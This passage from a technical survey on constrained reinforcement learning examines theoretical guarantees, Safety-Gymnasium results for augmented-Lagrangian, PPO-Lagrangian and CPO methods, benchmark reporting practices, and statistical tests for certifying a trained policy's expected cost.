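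Constants can make the requirements far stricter. For RPG-PD with four actions, γ = 0.9, τ = 0.01 and ε_bias = 10⁻⁸, the misfit term in the theorem alone allows a distance Φ of 0.04 from the regularised solution. By standard inequalities, the policy could then lose about 4.5 in return, out of a maximum of 10, when the target was a loss of at most 0.1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require ε_bias to be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The bound is probably pessimistic, but it is the only guarantee the theorem gives.

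*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the condition a little. Adding the same number to every action's logit in a state does not change the policy, so the features only have to represent differences between actions. In the corridor this halves the misfit, from 0.77 to 0.385. The analysis also covers an agent that has to explore an unknown environment, and it allows value estimates from a general class of functions. In the tabular case it reduces the number of episodes from 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶. The policy still has to be log-linear with a small ε_bias, and the experiment uses a synthetic problem with linear structure.

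### Has anyone measured ε_bias for a deep policy?

No published measurement of transfer error appears to exist, and the definitions make one difficult. Transfer error depends on the states that the optimal policy visits, which nobody knows before solving the problem. The worst-case version requires checking every state-action pair. Sampling noise is also an obstacle, since estimating one action value to within 10⁻⁴ takes about 100 million episodes if returns have a standard deviation of 1.

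*Finite-Time Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Neural Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2022) bounds the misfit of a policy network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model during training. The bound assumes that the action values belong to a suitable class of functions. Ding and colleagues cite wide networks as a case in which ε_bias can be very small. These results give a reason to expect a small error in principle, but no figure for the networks that people train.

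An engineer could measure how well a network fits action values on held-out data from its current policy. This would detect a bad fit, but it would not bound the transfer error even if the fit were good.

Even in small problems, the theorems predict performance poorly. The augmented-Lagrangian paper tests log-linear policies on Constrained Cliff World, with 60 features for 84 state-action pairs. Its own method converged to the optimal policy. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such theorem, did about as well. The log-linear version of RPG-PD, which has a theorem comparable to the paper's, did badly, and so did ReLOAD. The paper reports return and violation but not ε_bias, which can be computed exactly in a problem this small.

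### Deep networks on Safety-Gymnasium

The same paper also trains deep networks on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which simulated robots run forward with a limit of 25 on a speed-related cost. All the theorems above except the one for C-PG assume finitely many actions, so they would not cover these continuous-control tasks even with a perfect network.

The experiments combine the augmented Lagrangian with two policy optimisers, PPO and softmax policy mirror ascent (SPMA), and compare both combinations with PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Each method had 10 million samples and a grid search over its settings, though CPO's search was much narrower. The table gives the final policies' return and the amount by which their mean cost exceeded the limit, with the worst seed in brackets. A negative amount means the cost was below the limit.

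| Method | Ant: return | Ant: excess cost | Half-cheetah: return | Half-cheetah: excess cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian, SPMA | 3,202 | −2.7 (7.2) | 2,933 | −0.7 (1.9) | 1,687 | −6.1 (−2.7) |
| Augmented Lagrangian, PPO | 3,043 | 2.4 (12.7) | 2,934 | −7.1 (−3.8) | 1,644 | −9.9 (−2.9) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,224 | −5.0 (−2.3) | 3,010 | −7.7 (−3.2) | 1,675 | −6.6 (7.7) |
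| CPO | 3,011 | −11.3 (−4.0) | 2,686 | 6.2 (68.6) | 1,683 | 3.9 (50.1) |

The paper claims that its SPMA version satisfies the constraints most consistently and has lower mean and tail violations. The figures do not support the claim about means, since PPO-Lagrangian had a lower mean cost on all three tasks. The worst seeds of the two methods were also close, at 7.7 over the limit for PPO-Lagrangian and 7.2 for SPMA. Both methods did clearly better than CPO, whose worst seeds had costs of about 94 and 75 against a limit of 25. For consistency, the experimenters removed a common refinement of PPO-Lagrangian that rescales the objective as λ grows.

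"Worst" here means the worst training run, not the worst episode. The paper gives the number of seeds as both five and ten, but its percentiles are consistent with five values, each an average over ten test episodes. Ten episodes are few, and the average can hide a high-cost episode.

By contrast, on the navigation task that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the final PPO-Lagrangian policies exceeded the same limit on average. Running tasks penalise speed, which the robot controls directly, while navigation costs come from occasional contact with hazards, so success at running is weak evidence of success at navigation.

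### What benchmarks report

Many benchmark figures describe a period of training rather than the final policy. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages reward over the last 100 training steps and reports the share of safe policies during training, over five seeds. *CRAX* (2026) measures violation as the average overshoot across all of training, as a fraction of the cost budget. *CSPO* reports the share of epochs after the first 30% of training that exceed the limit, and how long the policy takes to recover.

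Such measures suit an agent that learns in the real world, but they are of little use for judging the final network. Even an average over the last ten epochs can satisfy the constraint while the policy keeps alternating between violating it and satisfying it with slack.

Averages over seeds can also hide a network that violates the limit. Five networks with costs of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 80 have a mean cost of 24, which is under a limit of 25. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of operations research problems, uses average evaluation reward and cost. It counts a problem as solved to reasonable optimality when the reward is within 35% of the optimum and the violation is below 25. It does flag large differences between the last training epoch and the evaluation, which a training curve alone would miss.

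Testing each network separately is more informative than averaging over epochs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports many of its results as averages over the last ten epochs, but it also tests six PPO-Lagrangian networks on a task in which a simulated car has to reach a goal. Each network ran for 200 episodes with deterministic actions. The mean cost was 36.1, although 79% of episodes stayed within the limit of 25. The 13.2% of episodes that cost more than four times the limit contributed at least 13 points to the mean.

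*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the most informative protocol of this group. For each of ten seeds, it selects one checkpoint using batches of ten episodes, then runs that checkpoint for 1,000 more episodes. It reports the largest violation across all 10,000 episodes and the safety rate of the worst seed. An episode counts as safe only if every state in it meets every constraint.

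### Testing one frozen network

Once training has stopped, the expected cost C of a network is a fixed number, and statistics can bound it without any assumption about how training worked. Run the network for n independent episodes and call the average cost Ĉ. If every episode costs between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr(C ≥ Ĉ + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/M²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives n = M² ln(20)/(2t²). An episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of 0 or 1 per step has M = 1,000, so a margin of t = 5 requires about 60,000 episodes. If the limit is 25 and the measured average is at most 20, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the expected cost is within the limit. The test takes 60 million steps, six times as many as the augmented-Lagrangian experiments used for training.

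With 1,000 episodes, the margin grows to 39. This is more than the limit of 25, so Hoeffding's inequality could not certify even a network with a measured cost of zero.

The inequality is this demanding because it allows for the worst case, in which half of the episodes cost 0 and half cost 1,000. Most policies vary much less. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the variance V measured in the test. At 95% confidence,

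C ≤ Ĉ + √(2V ln(40)/n) + 7M ln(40)/(3(n − 1))

For M = 1,000 and a margin of 5, the number of episodes depends on the measured standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of episode cost | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2,200 |
| 50 | 3,300 |
| 100 | 5,900 |
| 300 | 30,000 |
| 500 | 77,000 |

At a standard deviation of 500, the largest possible, this bound needs more episodes than Hoeffding's.

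The last term of the formula protects against rare high-cost episodes because it does not depend on the variance. Suppose a network has a cost of 1,000 in 3% of episodes and zero in the rest, so that its expected cost is 30. All the episodes in a test would have zero cost 74% of the time with ten episodes, and 22% of the time with fifty. The measured variance would then be zero, and an ordinary confidence interval would shrink to a single point at zero cost. The last term keeps the bound wide until the test is large enough to be likely to include high-cost episodes.

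If the requirement applies to individual episodes, the range M does not matter. A network that stays within the limit in all of 299 independent episodes has, with 95% confidence, a violation rate below 1%. With 1,000 episodes and no violations, the bound is 0.3%.

The test episodes must have played no part in choosing the network. If an operator tests 20 checkpoints that all slightly exceed the limit, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is up to 64%. Correcting for this with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 120,000 episodes per checkpoint. The operator can use fewer episodes by choosing one checkpoint with a small batch, as in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, and running the full test only on that one.

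### What a passed test leaves out

The theorems bound how far the network's reward falls below the optimum P⋆, but a test cannot, because P⋆ is unknown. Weak duality gives an upper bound on P⋆ only if the Lagrangian can be maximised exactly, which deep training does not do.

The bound also applies only to the policy as tested. It does not carry over if the operator tests the network with deterministic actions and then deploys it with random ones, or if the network keeps learning after the test. It bounds only the cost that the operator measured. Most tests add up cost without discounting, whereas the theorems in this section for endless tasks use a discounted sum.

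The largest omission is a change in the environment. If a new floor surface or a worn joint affects a fraction f of episodes, the expected cost can rise by up to 1,000f, so a change that affects one episode in 200 can use up the margin of 5. Testing under varied conditions helps, but the result is still an average. A robot tested on ten kinds of floor could have an average cost of 20 with a cost of 0 on nine of them and 200 on the tenth. An operator who knows where the robot will work should test it there, or run a full set of episodes on each kind of floor.
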